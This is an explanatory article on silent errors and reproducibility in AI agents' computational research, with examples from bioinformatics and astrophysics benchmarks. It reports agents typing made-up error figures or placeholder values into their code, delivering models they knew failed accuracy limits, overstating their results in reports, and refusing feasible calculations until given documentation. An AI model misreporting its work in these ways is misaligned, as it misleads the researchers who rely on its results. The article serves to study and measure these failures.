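# Silent errors and reproducibility in computational research run by AI agents

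## What silent errors are, and what it means to reproduce a result

Computational research uses programs to turn raw data into the numbers, tables and figures of a scientific paper. AI agents now write and run many of those programs. An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions, such as writing and running code, plus the software that lets it do so. The part of that software that gives the model its tools, files and rules for a task is called the harness. When an agent's program crashes, the failure is obvious. A silent error is a fault that lets the work finish but produces a wrong result without warning, and the wrong number can look as plausible as the right one.

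### From raw data to a reported number

A workflow, or pipeline, is a chain of computing steps from raw data to a reported result. A typical one comes from biology. Suppose a biologist wants to know what share of the bacteria in a water sample belongs to a certain genus. A sequencing machine reads the DNA in the sample and stores its measurements as raw signal files. Chen, Lu and Ho (2026), in *microbiONT*, describe software that takes such files through six steps:

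1. One tool converts the signals into DNA sequences, or "reads".
2. A filter discards reads of poor quality or unsuitable length.
3. Another tool strips off the sequences added in the laboratory and sorts the reads by sample.
4. A plotting tool shows quality statistics.
5. A classifier compares the reads with a reference database and assigns them to microbes.
6. Scripts turn the assignments into a table of abundances, from which the biologist takes the number for the paper.

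Each step involves a decision, such as how strict to make the filter or which database to use, and these decisions change the answer. Chen and colleagues tested their workflow on a commercial mixture of bacteria whose known composition gave them a ground truth to score results against. Their workflow's estimates matched the true composition fairly well (R² between 0.76 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit). A widely used alternative, run on the same samples, scored between 0.35 and 0.40. Both workflows finished normally. An ordinary water sample has no known composition, so the biologist would have no direct way to tell which table was closer to the truth.

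In a conventional workflow, people make most of these decisions before the run starts, whereas an agent can make them during the analysis. In their review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may swap one tool for another after a failed installation, or change a threshold because an output file came out empty. The same agent may then interpret the result and write the report. Human analysts make most of the same mistakes, but with an agent, a bad early choice, such as the wrong version of a reference genome, can pass through alignment, annotation, figures and text without anyone else looking at it.

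Ang and colleagues pay special attention to automatic retries. When a run fails, an agent might correct a misspelled file path, which is a technical repair, or loosen a quality threshold until the program produces output, which may change what the result means. If the agent keeps only its last successful run, a reader cannot tell which it did. The remedy is a log, or trace, that records each step the agent took and what its programs returned.

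### Loud and silent errors

A loud error stops the program or produces an error message. The microbiONT software includes an AI assistant, built on the 2024 model Llama 3.1, that turns a plain-language request into a command. Chen and colleagues sorted the assistant's mistakes by how much harm they could do. Sometimes the assistant invented a parameter, and the computer rejected the command before it could harm the data. Other times it misread the request and wrote a valid command that was unsuitable for the analysis. Such a command runs without warning, and it may correct the reads too much or too little and so assign them to the wrong microbes. The software therefore prompts the user to approve each command before it runs.

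On 30 test requests, the assistant's first command was right 71.3% of the time. Allowing up to five attempts raised the figure above 96%, but the user still has to recognise the right command among them. Error messages help rule out some wrong commands, but a silent error has to be noticed by someone who knows what the command should have been. Silent errors also make debugging (finding and repairing the cause of a fault in code, data or environment) harder, because it usually starts from an error message and a silent error doesn't produce one.

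Silent errors are common in agents' work. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered an incorrect result that looked normal and reported no failure.

Silent errors occur even in short workflows. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked the model Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer questions from the databases of Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Some questions were as simple as a population figure or the gap between two unemployment rates. When the model received only the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format, 64.8% of the programs that ran properly gave a wrong answer. When it also received a description of the dataset's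 codes and units, and up to two retries after a failed run, the share fell to 20.7%.

Agents check their work, but they often check the wrong thing. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate scientific software, reports 18 failed runs in which the agent declared the task done without detecting a wrong setting or a lossy export. The agents had counted rows and looked at the shape of the files, which can catch a missing or truncated file but not a wrong value.

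### Where silent errors enter

The input data may be wrong, or the agent may misunderstand them. Sample labels may be swapped, or a file may contain a different kind of data than the analysis requires. The agent may also select the wrong part of a sound dataset. Necula's example is using the total population to answer a question about the labour force. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, errors of scope or selection were the most common type.

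Tools and databases can fail silently too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools that agents can call. In many of the problems it found, the tool returned less information or narrower coverage than the task needed. An agent that mistakes a partial list for a full one will carry the omission into its later steps.

The most familiar silent errors are in code. A program can still run with a flipped sign or with degrees and radians mixed up. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying how to match the rows, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows instead of five. Yan and colleagues built a system that rejects such a merge before it runs and prompts the agent for a matching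 rule, so the error no longer goes unnoticed. Across the 1,054 tasks, their system made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, so explicit checks helped but most of the errors remained.

Statistical choices are harder to classify. Some are plain mistakes, such as treating thousands of cells from a few patients as if each cell were an independent patient, which makes a result look far more certain than it is. Others are matters of judgement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same trading data for one US stock fund and the same six hypotheses. One hypothesis was about trading volume, which can defensibly be measured in dollars or in shares, and the choice between the two explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates.

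Such a choice becomes an error when the question or the protocol called for the other option. A protocol is the set of methods, comparisons and records that researchers fix before they run an analysis. Protocol adherence means following the protocol and disclosing any departures in the report. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, prescribes methods for its tasks and has separate labels for agents that used a different method and agents that used the required method with the wrong settings.

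The last place an error can enter is the report itself. It may contain a number that no run produced, or a conclusion stronger than the analysis supports. BixBench3 also has a label for made-up or placeholder values that an agent wrote in place of real output, sometimes to cover up a failed analysis. To rule this out, a reader needs the result's provenance, the record of which data, code and run produced it. Reading the report alone is a weak safeguard. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned different personas to agents, which often drew opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Independent AI reviewers still passed 86% of the reports on their methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts.

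### Reproducible, replicable and correct

If reading a report is not enough, an obvious next step is to rerun the analysis. Scientists use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" for this, but different fields have given them opposite meanings. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) is the usual reference. It defines reproducibility, or computational reproducibility, as getting consistent results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data.

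Someone who reproduces a result by rerunning the same code on the same data can often expect identical numbers. Replicating it in a new study brings new samples and new measurement error, so the results need to agree only within the uncertainty of the system under study. A sound finding may fail to replicate even if no one made a mistake.

Running an agent's analysis again can mean two things. Rerunning the code the agent left behind tests computational reproducibility. Giving the agent the same data and question again comes closer to testing robustness, because it may write different code and choose a different method, as Gao and Xiao's 150 agents did. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mcmanus and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as whether a claim survives other reasonable analytical decisions on the same data.

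Even the simpler test needs material that is often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds, the starting values that let someone repeat a program's random choices exactly.

A result can be reproducible and still wrong. The National Academies point out that if nobody notices an error in the code, running the code again may give the same wrong answer. The faulty merge of two rankings would produce the same 25 rows every time.

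A result can be reproducible even when the study behind it contains errors. Brodeur and colleagues organised teams to re-examine 110 recent articles from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams could reproduce about 85% of the published claims, but they also found coding errors, or discrepancies between code and article, in roughly a quarter of the studies. The true share is probably higher, because many authors had not supplied their raw data or the code that cleaned it. Some of the problems were serious, including observations duplicated on a large scale and a main treatment variable with the wrong labels, though not every error changed a conclusion.

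Conversely, a correct result may fail to reproduce because a file is missing or the code no longer runs. Reproduction is still worth the effort, because it confirms that the published numbers come from the published code, and it gives other people something specific to inspect for errors.

### How small risks add up

The more steps a workflow has, the more likely it is to contain a silent error. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a silent error. The chance of at least one silent error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%. If a check at every step catches half of the errors, and someone repairs those it catches, the risk per step falls to 1% and the chance that at least one error remains falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

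Real steps are rarely independent. If ten steps, each with a 2% chance of error, always failed together, the chance of any error would be 2%, but each failure would spoil the whole analysis. If no two ever failed in the same run, the chance would be 20%. Agents' errors tend to occur together because later steps build on earlier ones. For this reason, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, separates new mistakes in a task from those carried over from previous tasks.

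Repeated runs are not independent either. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had older models try to repair 50 real software bugs five times each. GPT-5 failed on 56% of its runs. If each run had independently had a 56% chance of failure, GPT-5 would have failed all five runs on about three bugs, but it did so on 19. Part of the gap exists because some bugs are harder than others, but Mehta also found that the failed repairs for a given bug closely resembled one another. The model was repeating the same misreading, so agreement between its runs was poor evidence that they were right.

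### Measuring a checker

The calculation above assumed a check that catches half of all errors. A verifier, or checker, is a program, model or person that examines finished work for errors. To measure what fraction of errors a real verifier catches, researchers run it on work where they already know which items are wrong. The invented counts below describe a verifier that examined 1,000 reported results, 200 of which contained an error.

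| | Flagged as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the verifier finds, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If a positive verdict is a flag, precision is 150 of 230, or 65%. For verifiers that certify work as correct, a positive verdict is a pass, and the same table gives a precision of 720 of 770, or 94%. A reported precision therefore means little unless the reader knows which verdict counts as positive.

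Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 results were wrong and the verifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate. It would then flag 15 real errors and 98 sound results, so its precision would drop to 13%. Someone checking the flags would spend most of their time on sound results.

All these figures depend on the ground truth and on the program that compares answers with it, and either can be faulty. Necula's first scoring program marked correct answers as wrong because it required a format for rankings and units that the instructions to the model had never specified. In one version of the experiment, the model appeared to get 53.3% of the answers right. After Necula specified the format and reran the test, the figure was 76.7%.

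## Astrophysics: wrong answers without an error message

Astrophysics often has the ground truth needed to count silent errors, because its physical models are precise and its standard programs and published measurements supply reference values. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) used this ground truth to test CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several agents share the work of an analysis. *Multi-Agent System for Cosmological Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes an early version, which looked up relevant documents as it worked. CMBAgent now does the research in Denario, a project that turns agents' results into complete manuscripts.

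Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent 14 short computing tasks with exact reference answers, and four research problems whose answers they took from the literature.

### Scoring the computing tasks

The 14 tasks use CAMB (Code for Anisotropies in the Microwave Background), a standard cosmology program. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe, and it varies slightly across the sky. CAMB takes a few numbers that describe the universe, such as its expansion rate and how much ordinary and dark matter it contains, and calculates how strong the variations should be at each angular scale. Cosmologists call the resulting curve a power spectrum. Six tasks need a single call to the program, while the hardest combine several calls with further processing.

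Three systems attempted each task ten times, for a total of 420 trials:

- the model GPT-4o-mini alone, with one chance to write a program
- CMBAgent running on the same model, with up to 50 rounds of work
- CMBAgent with access to CAMB's documentation as well

Rawat and Flek scored each trial from 0 to 1 on three measures. The execution success score is 1 if the program produced a numerical file of the right shape, covering at least 95% of the expected range and number of points, and 0 otherwise. A trial can score 1 even if the numbers in the file are completely wrong.

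Parameter accuracy compares the settings in the agent's code with those in the reference program. It equals 1 minus the weighted average of the relative errors, where each error is capped at 1 and a missing setting counts as an error of 1. If a task has five equally weighted settings, an agent that gets one 10% wrong scores 1 − 0.1/5 = 0.98, and an agent that leaves one out scores 0.80.

The numerical accuracy score compares the agent's curve with the reference curve. Half of the score is the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the curves match in size as well as shape. Percentage differences count for 30%, and the typical error relative to the height of the curve counts for 20%.

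The final score is parameter accuracy times numerical accuracy, or 0 if execution failed. Because the two marks are multiplied together, perfect settings cannot make up for a worthless curve. Each trial also falls into one of four classes:

- A, code failure: the program produced no valid file.
- B, wrong parameters: the file is valid, but parameter accuracy is below 0.5.
- C, wrong computation: parameter accuracy is at least 0.5, but numerical accuracy is below 0.5.
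- D, correct: both marks are at least 0.5.

Classes B and C are silent errors. Class D has a low threshold, since a trial with two marks of 0.5 counts as correct even though its final score is only 0.25.

### What the documentation changed

| System | Trials with a valid file | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

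The paper's abstract is confusing because it reports a roughly sixfold improvement from documentation but compares a score of 0.85 with one of about 0 "without context". The sixfold improvement is from 0.15 to 0.85, while the bare model scored about 0.

The bare model mostly failed visibly, with about 91% of its trials in class A. CMBAgent without documentation got far more programs to run, but about 47% of its trials, or roughly three quarters of those that produced a valid file, landed in class C. The extra rounds of work had replaced many visible errors with silent ones. Most of the running programs were correct only when CMBAgent had the documentation.

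Even with documentation, CMBAgent failed badly on two of the 14 tasks. If its overall average is 0.85, the other 12 must have averaged about 0.98, so nearly all of the lost score came from these two.

In Task 10, the reference answer was the raw power spectrum, written C_ℓ, where a larger ℓ means finer detail on the sky. The CAMB manual page *Calculation results* explains that the program multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π unless the user sets `raw_cl=True`. In most trials the agent left this setting out. The factor is only about 1 at ℓ = 2, but it made the values in those trials about 102,000 times too high at ℓ = 800 (800 × 801/2π). Every trial also omitted a contribution from gravitational waves in the early universe. The mean score was 0.09.

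Rawat and Flek attribute the failure partly to the documentation, which they say does not prescribe the units for this quantity. The current manual does state the default, under the word "IMPORTANT". But both forms of the spectrum are legitimate, and an agent cannot learn from a manual which one a particular task requires.

Task 14 involves delensing, which removes the distortion that matter has added to the background radiation on its way to Earth. The efficiency of delensing depends on the angular scale. The agent correctly calculated the efficiency at each scale, then replaced all the values with their average. This removed the variation, so the concordance with the reference curve was about 0 and the mean score was 0.02. An average is a valid number, so using one doesn't cause a program to stop. For example, CAMB's own function for partly delensed spectra accepts either a single number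 or a list with one value per scale.

### A Hubble constant from data that cannot supply one

For the four research problems, CMBAgent ran in a mode that splits a problem into steps, has agents criticise the work, and allows up to five retries per step. The retries helped it recover from outdated function calls, the most common fault. Rawat and Flek planned five trials of each problem and scored the results against published values.

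In one problem, the agent had to estimate two quantities from the Union2.1 catalogue of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach roughly the same true brightness. The quantities were the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy and the Hubble constant, which is the present rate of expansion. The catalogue can be used to determine only the dark energy share.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a higher number means a fainter object. A supernova's apparent magnitude is

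m = M + F(z) − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + constant

where M is its true brightness expressed as a magnitude, H₀ is the Hubble constant, and F(z) depends on the redshift z and the dark-energy share. Raising H₀ by 10% lowers every m by 5 log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.21. Making every supernova intrinsically fainter by 0.21 magnitudes cancels the change exactly. The data therefore fix the shape of F, and with it the dark-energy share, but they cannot separate H₀ from M without an independent measurement of distance.

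CMBAgent completed four of the five trials. In the example Rawat and Flek print, it reported a Hubble constant of 69.99 ± 0.34 kilometres per second per megaparsec, as if it were as reliable as its estimate of dark energy. No trial included a warning.

Rawat and Flek say that this value only reflects the agent's prior, the range it allowed before looking at the data, which was uniform from 50 to 90. That can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of about 11.5, not 0.34. The value more likely comes from the data file, which lists distance moduli (m − M). Calculating these requires assuming a value for M, and the fit returns the Hubble constant implied by that assumption. Under either explanation, the agent presented an assumption as a measurement. Adding the same amount to every distance modulus would have exposed the problem, because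 the Hubble constant would have changed while the dark-energy share stayed the same.

The paper also faults the agent for treating the Hubble constant as a free parameter without permission, but the prompt in the paper's appendix includes that instruction. The agent failed by carrying out a naive request without saying what was wrong with it.

The trials nevertheless scored 0.97. For each quantity with a published reference value, the score is

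max(0, 1 − |estimate − reference| / (3 × reference uncertainty))

and the result for a problem is the average over its quantities. Here the only such quantity was the dark-energy share, with a reference of 0.720 ± 0.020. The agent's mean estimate was 0.722, which gives 1 − 0.002/0.060 ≈ 0.97. The Hubble constant did not enter the calculation. If Rawat and Flek had included it with a mark of 0, the score would have been about 0.48.

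### An impossible galaxy halo and two other problems

The galaxy NGC 3198 rotates faster than its visible matter can explain, so astronomers infer that a halo of dark matter surrounds it. CMBAgent had to estimate the halo's mass and its concentration, a measure of how tightly the mass gathers towards the centre. A heavy, diffuse halo is hard to distinguish from a lighter, compact one because they can produce similar rotation curves.

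All five trials failed, with a score of 0.05. Their mass estimates ranged from about 10 billion to 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, against a reference value of about 930 billion. Three trials gave unphysical concentrations: two were below 2, and one hit the upper limit of 30 that the agent had set. In one trial the agent mentioned that its uncertainty region was stretched, but it did not flag the unphysical values in any of them.

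A plot would not have revealed the error. In one trial, the curve fit the data acceptably even though the concentration was 1.19, a value that Rawat and Flek call physically impossible. Under the scoring formula, that concentration still scores about 0.07 (1 − 5.61/6.0) because the reference value is so uncertain (6.8 ± 2.0).

The opposite happened with a problem on gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Four of the five trials produced no usable output. The fifth gave physically sensible results, but its ratio of inferred to observed stellar speeds was 1.05, compared with a reference value of 1.019 ± 0.008. This error of about 3% earned a score of 0 because the reference value's uncertainty was so small. The scores measure distance from a published value in units of its uncertainty, so they are a poor guide to how serious an error is.

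The remaining problem, on how a planet's radius depends on its mass, scored 0.73. The relation changes slope at a "break mass", for which the published value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. Three trials gave 127, 203 and 118. Another gave a logarithm of 4.94 on a scale that Rawat and Flek could not match to the reference. If it is a natural logarithm, the break mass would be about 140 Earth masses, which is reasonable but unclearly labelled. The trial that gave 203 also had the wrong slope for large planets and would earn only about 0.18 by the formula, so the trials varied widely in ways the 0.73 does not show.

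These results need some caution because the computing tasks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The paper's summary table also lists five completed trials for the planet problem, while part of the text gives four. Rawat and Flek left out the mode in which a person guides CMBAgent. In the talk *Agent-Driven Approach to Cosmological Parameter Inference*, Xu, one of CMBAgent's developers, answers the question of whether agents can solve cosmology problems from start to finish with "Yes, with an expert in the field".

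### Stronger models

Newer models are far better at this kind of work, but they still make silent errors. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested 15 agent configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on eight tasks about gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that merging black holes produce. The agents could test their own work, but a separate process that they could not alter calculated the official scores on the full validation data.

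Five agents independently found the same way to predict the frequencies at which a newly merged black hole vibrates, with a typical error of about one part in a trillion. But on the hardest modelling task, even the best agent's waveforms were about 30 times less accurate than the target. Newer models did not always do better. On a task to turn a new theoretical correction into code, Opus 4.7's waveform differed from the reference by 0.000005, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, while Opus 4.8's differed by 0.71.

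The agents' own evaluations were less reliable than their code. Opus 4.7 checked its waveform model on just 20 validation samples. GPT-5.5 used the average absolute error where the instructions required a formula that penalises large misses more heavily. The smaller model Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models on four tasks, with error figures typed directly into the code. In each case, the agent's own report would have misled a reader about the quality of the work.

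Islam and colleagues also searched the agents' change logs for 21 phrasings that would indicate a negative result, and found none in the logs of nine of the 13 agents they scored. This is at most suggestive, because an agent could have admitted a failure in other words. Error counts in such records also depend heavily on definitions. Two sets of diagnostic scripts, written by different models, found 34 and 78 evaluation problems in the agents' files.

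Sometimes an agent already has evidence that its result is wrong. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents built models of physical systems and adjusted them to fit experimental data. Of 47 runs that met the formal requirements but failed the accuracy test, 41 already exceeded the error limit on the data the agents had used for fitting. Some agents missed or misjudged the comparison with the limit, but at least as many made it and delivered the model anyway.

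One response is to take such decisions away from the language model. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) argues that physics simulations should use fixed code to build, calculate and check whatever does not need a model's judgement. For NGC 3198, a few lines of code could have rejected any halo with a concentration below 2 or at the edge of the allowed range. This check would have stopped three of the five trials, but the other two would have passed with masses that were also far from the reference.

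Other errors leave no such clue in the output. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a 3-femtosecond time step, which can corrupt a simulation's thermodynamics without crashing it. Only someone who inspects the script will find it. The tools that agents write for later use can also contain errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 215 of 222 agent-written tools gave wrong results on every new input. The paper's pipeline therefore checks each tool before adding it to the collection, and checks again when an agent reports a number.

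### Agents that rerun published physics

Published papers offer a larger supply of reference answers. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers and developed with the papers' authors. Each task has a numerical answer, and the agents received the papers with these answers removed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 88% of the tasks but scored 22%. Agents often replaced a difficult method with a simplified one, a mistake that experts could see but non-experts might miss.

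In *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote the code for 30 physics papers from scratch. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method but 21% for the accuracy of its data, and 34% overall. No agent reproduced a whole paper correctly. In one nuclear-physics task, the agent solved a much simpler equation than the paper required. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, which could easily reassure a reader, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million.

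*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) reports more favourable results. Claude Opus 4.6 reran calculations from 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that computes the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Across 571 numerical claims, 75.8% of the agent's values fell within 5% of the published ones, and the median difference was 0.9%.

The model explains only part of the gap. Huang's agents used an established program, whereas those in *PRBench* had to write their own. Huang's agents also chose which claims to attempt within a budget of two to four hours per paper, and claims they declared out of scope did not count against them. Most importantly, they could see the published answer. A mismatch then works as an error message, prompting the agent to look again, and original research has no such signal. Agents can also copy a visible answer. When Ye and colleagues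 left the answers in the papers, copying raised some agents' scores by 15–20% or more.

Good instructions helped here, as they had with CAMB. Early in the project, agents often abandoned calculations as impossible in Quantum ESPRESSO, although the program could do them. In a comparison on 15 papers, these false refusals disappeared when Huang added two short text files about the program and a rule that agents consult them before giving up.

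Rerunning the calculations also turned up possible problems in the papers. The agents raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the 111 papers without being asked to criticise them, and raised 85 of these only after running a calculation. For example, the agent calculated an energy splitting of 429 thousandths of an electronvolt for a single layer of tungsten disulfide, where the paper had 571. The agent was probably right, because the same method matched the paper's value for a related material to within 2%, and experiments on tungsten disulfide give 400 to 410.

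Reading may still be useful for finding errors. As Huang acknowledges, the papers had already passed peer review, which removes many of the errors a reader can see. Huang also classified the concerns alone, and researchers have disputed some of the errors that AI tools reported in published astrophysics papers.

Huang then had agents examine in depth a paper claiming that transistors made from two new materials would perform well even with a gate only five nanometres long. A person and an agent spent about a week getting the calculations to work, mainly because an old simulation program failed silently. Agents then worked alone and found that the paper's calculations used zero electrical resistance for the contacts, and that a realistic value would undermine the five-nanometre claim. None of the 21 concerns in the published peer review covered this point.

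The agents' written critique also contained an error. It highlighted a negative vibration frequency that came from drawing a straight line through three calculated points where theory predicts a curve. The calculations had run normally, and a human reviewer of Huang's own paper caught the mistake by reading the text.

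## Bioinformatics: corrupted inputs, decoy files and repeated runs

The agents in the astrophysics tests worked from sound data. Biologists cannot always rely on their data, because sequencing runs fail, people mix up sample labels, and a project folder may contain files from another experiment. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the inputs of biological analyses and examined what an agent did with them. They also repeated the analyses on intact data to see how much the results varied between runs.

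### What a completion score measures

BioAgent Bench appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has ten tasks, each starting from data files and ending with a table of results.

Three tasks concern genetic variants, the places where one DNA sequence differs from another. The agent has to list the variants in a well-studied human sample, find the mutation behind cystic fibrosis in a family, and find the mutations that two laboratory-evolved lines of the bacterium *E. coli* share. Four tasks concern gene activity, which laboratories usually measure by sequencing RNA. The agent counts RNA transcripts in simulated data, compares a yeast in two forms of growth, measures how muscle cells respond to exercise, and compares three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease. In two tasks, the agent identifies the organisms in a mixed sample, either bacteria from a Mexican basin with and without added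 nutrients or viruses in the faeces of a sick dolphin. In the last task, it compares four bacterial genomes to find groups of genes that evolved together.

The main score is the completion rate, the share of a task's required steps that the agent finished. In single runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 100%, and three other closed models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded 90%. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was GLM-4.7, which scored 82.5% there. The harness made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 97% in Codex CLI and 68% in OpenCode.

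Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the agent using its final table, the expected table, and a list of the folders and files it had created. The grader's instructions were to put completion of the pipeline ahead of correct results, and to count a step as done if the expected files were present. An agent that compared its DNA reads with the wrong reference genome would leave much the same files as one that used the right genome. A score of 100% therefore shows that the agent finished the pipeline, but is only weak evidence that its numbers are right.

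*Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four agents delivered a final result on the same ten tasks, and how often that result matched the expected one. The simplest agent delivered results on nine tasks, but only two matched. Another also delivered nine, of which five matched. The best two each delivered all ten, of which eight matched.

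### Corrupted files, decoys and padded prompts

Fa and colleagues disturbed each task in three ways. They corrupted some input files, added a decoy file that the agent should ignore, or padded the prompt with 800 to 1,900 words of on-topic but useless background. They ran each disturbed task once and inspected the agent's trace by hand. For corrupted data, they read the messages and commands that mentioned a damaged file to see whether the agent flagged the problem and whether it carried on regardless. For decoys, they checked whether the agent's commands or scripts had used the file.

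The table gives the results, with the overlap between repeated runs on intact data in the last column.

| Task | Noticed corruption | Ignored decoy | Change in completion with padded prompt (percentage points) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's mouse models | No | Yes | −12.5 | 0.16 |
| Four bacterial genomes | No | No | −20 | 0.004 |
| Cystic fibrosis | No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
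| Yeast gene activity | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.98 |
| *E. coli* evolution | Yes | Yes | +75 | 0.00 |
| Human variants | Yes | Yes | −20 | one run only |
| Bacteria and nutrients | Yes | No | −100 | 0.40 |
| Muscle cells | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.11 |
| Transcript counts | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dolphin viruses | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |

The agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks but often carried on anyway. In three of the seven, it tried to work around it, typically by using a different analysis or other reference data from the internet. In the transcript task, it kept going until a later program failed.

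The agent responded correctly to corrupted input in the muscle-cell task. The input is a matrix that records how many RNA molecules of each gene were detected in each cell. Fa and colleagues changed every recorded count to 777. The file format was still valid, but the agent identified the data as corrupt and stopped.

The cystic fibrosis task uses data from 17 members of one family, and the prompt names the three siblings who have the disease. Because the disease is recessive, the agent has to look for a variant that these siblings inherited from both parents. Fa and colleagues scrambled the sample information so that it contradicted the prompt. The agent missed the conflict, which it could have found by comparing the file with the prompt, and reported an incorrect result. On intact data, it had found the same variant in all four runs, so its consistency there did not predict how it would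 handle bad data.

The type of damage probably explains much of the difference between tasks. In six tasks, Fa and colleagues replaced about 90% of the letters in sequencing files with N, which stands for an unknown base, and set all the quality scores to zero. The agent noticed this every time. In the other four, it noticed only the 777s. It missed the scrambled family data, a table of gene statistics filled with constant values, and 1,600 extra letters scattered through bacterial genomes. Fa and colleagues argue that a human practitioner would typically see that such files can't be trusted. That is plausible for a column of identical values, but a bacterial genome has millions of letters, and few people would spot 1,600 extra ones without running a check.

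The agent mistakenly used decoy files in two tasks. In the comparison of four bacterial genomes, it loaded every file with a certain filename ending, including an *E. coli* genome that did not belong in the comparison. In the nutrient task, it used a virus database to identify bacteria. Both errors are silent because a program can run normally on the wrong data, such as five genomes instead of four.

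Padding the prompt had a more visible effect. Fa and colleagues report that agents completed 28% fewer steps, which matches the average change across the ten tasks in percentage points. Completion fell from 100% to zero in three tasks, did not change in three others, and rose by 75 points in the *E. coli* task. The agent must therefore have finished at most a quarter of the *E. coli* steps with the ordinary prompt, so a single trial per task is weak evidence for any of these figures. Where completion fell to zero, the agent restated the instructions in various ways and then quit, a failure that would be easy to notice.

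The models in these tests date from late 2025. Newer models still score lower when given faulty information, at least outside biology. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in professional and software tasks. Ten models' scores fell by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 26% on another. Claude Opus 5's scores fell by 16% and 12%. Xu and colleagues also read the traces of 30 runs in which a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed tasks it had completed before the change, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information.

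Software can be built to refuse bad input. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) mentions a genetic tool that once returned "all-normal" results for an empty file and now stops with an error. Detecting subtler faults requires judging whether the data make sense, and *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) makes that judgement part of the task. According to *BixBench3*, the 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro* use simulated data that may contain errors, and each requires 3 to 13 interdependent statistical decisions.

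### Same data, different results

Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on each task with intact data, except the human variant task, which needed too much computing. They compared the final tables using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two runs each list 100 genes and share 60, they name 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 distinct genes, so the index is 60/140, or 0.43.

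Fa and colleagues report a mean overlap of 0.43, but the nine values in their table average 0.48. Dividing their sum by ten gives 0.43, so the published mean seems to include a zero for the task that ran only once. Few tasks were close to either mean. Three had an overlap of 0.98 or more, and four were below 0.2.

For tasks with numerical results, Fa and colleagues also calculated the correlation between runs, which averaged 0.73 across six tasks. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement between runs because it covers only the items that all four runs reported. In the muscle-cell task, the runs shared so few items that the correlation leaves out most of their disagreement.

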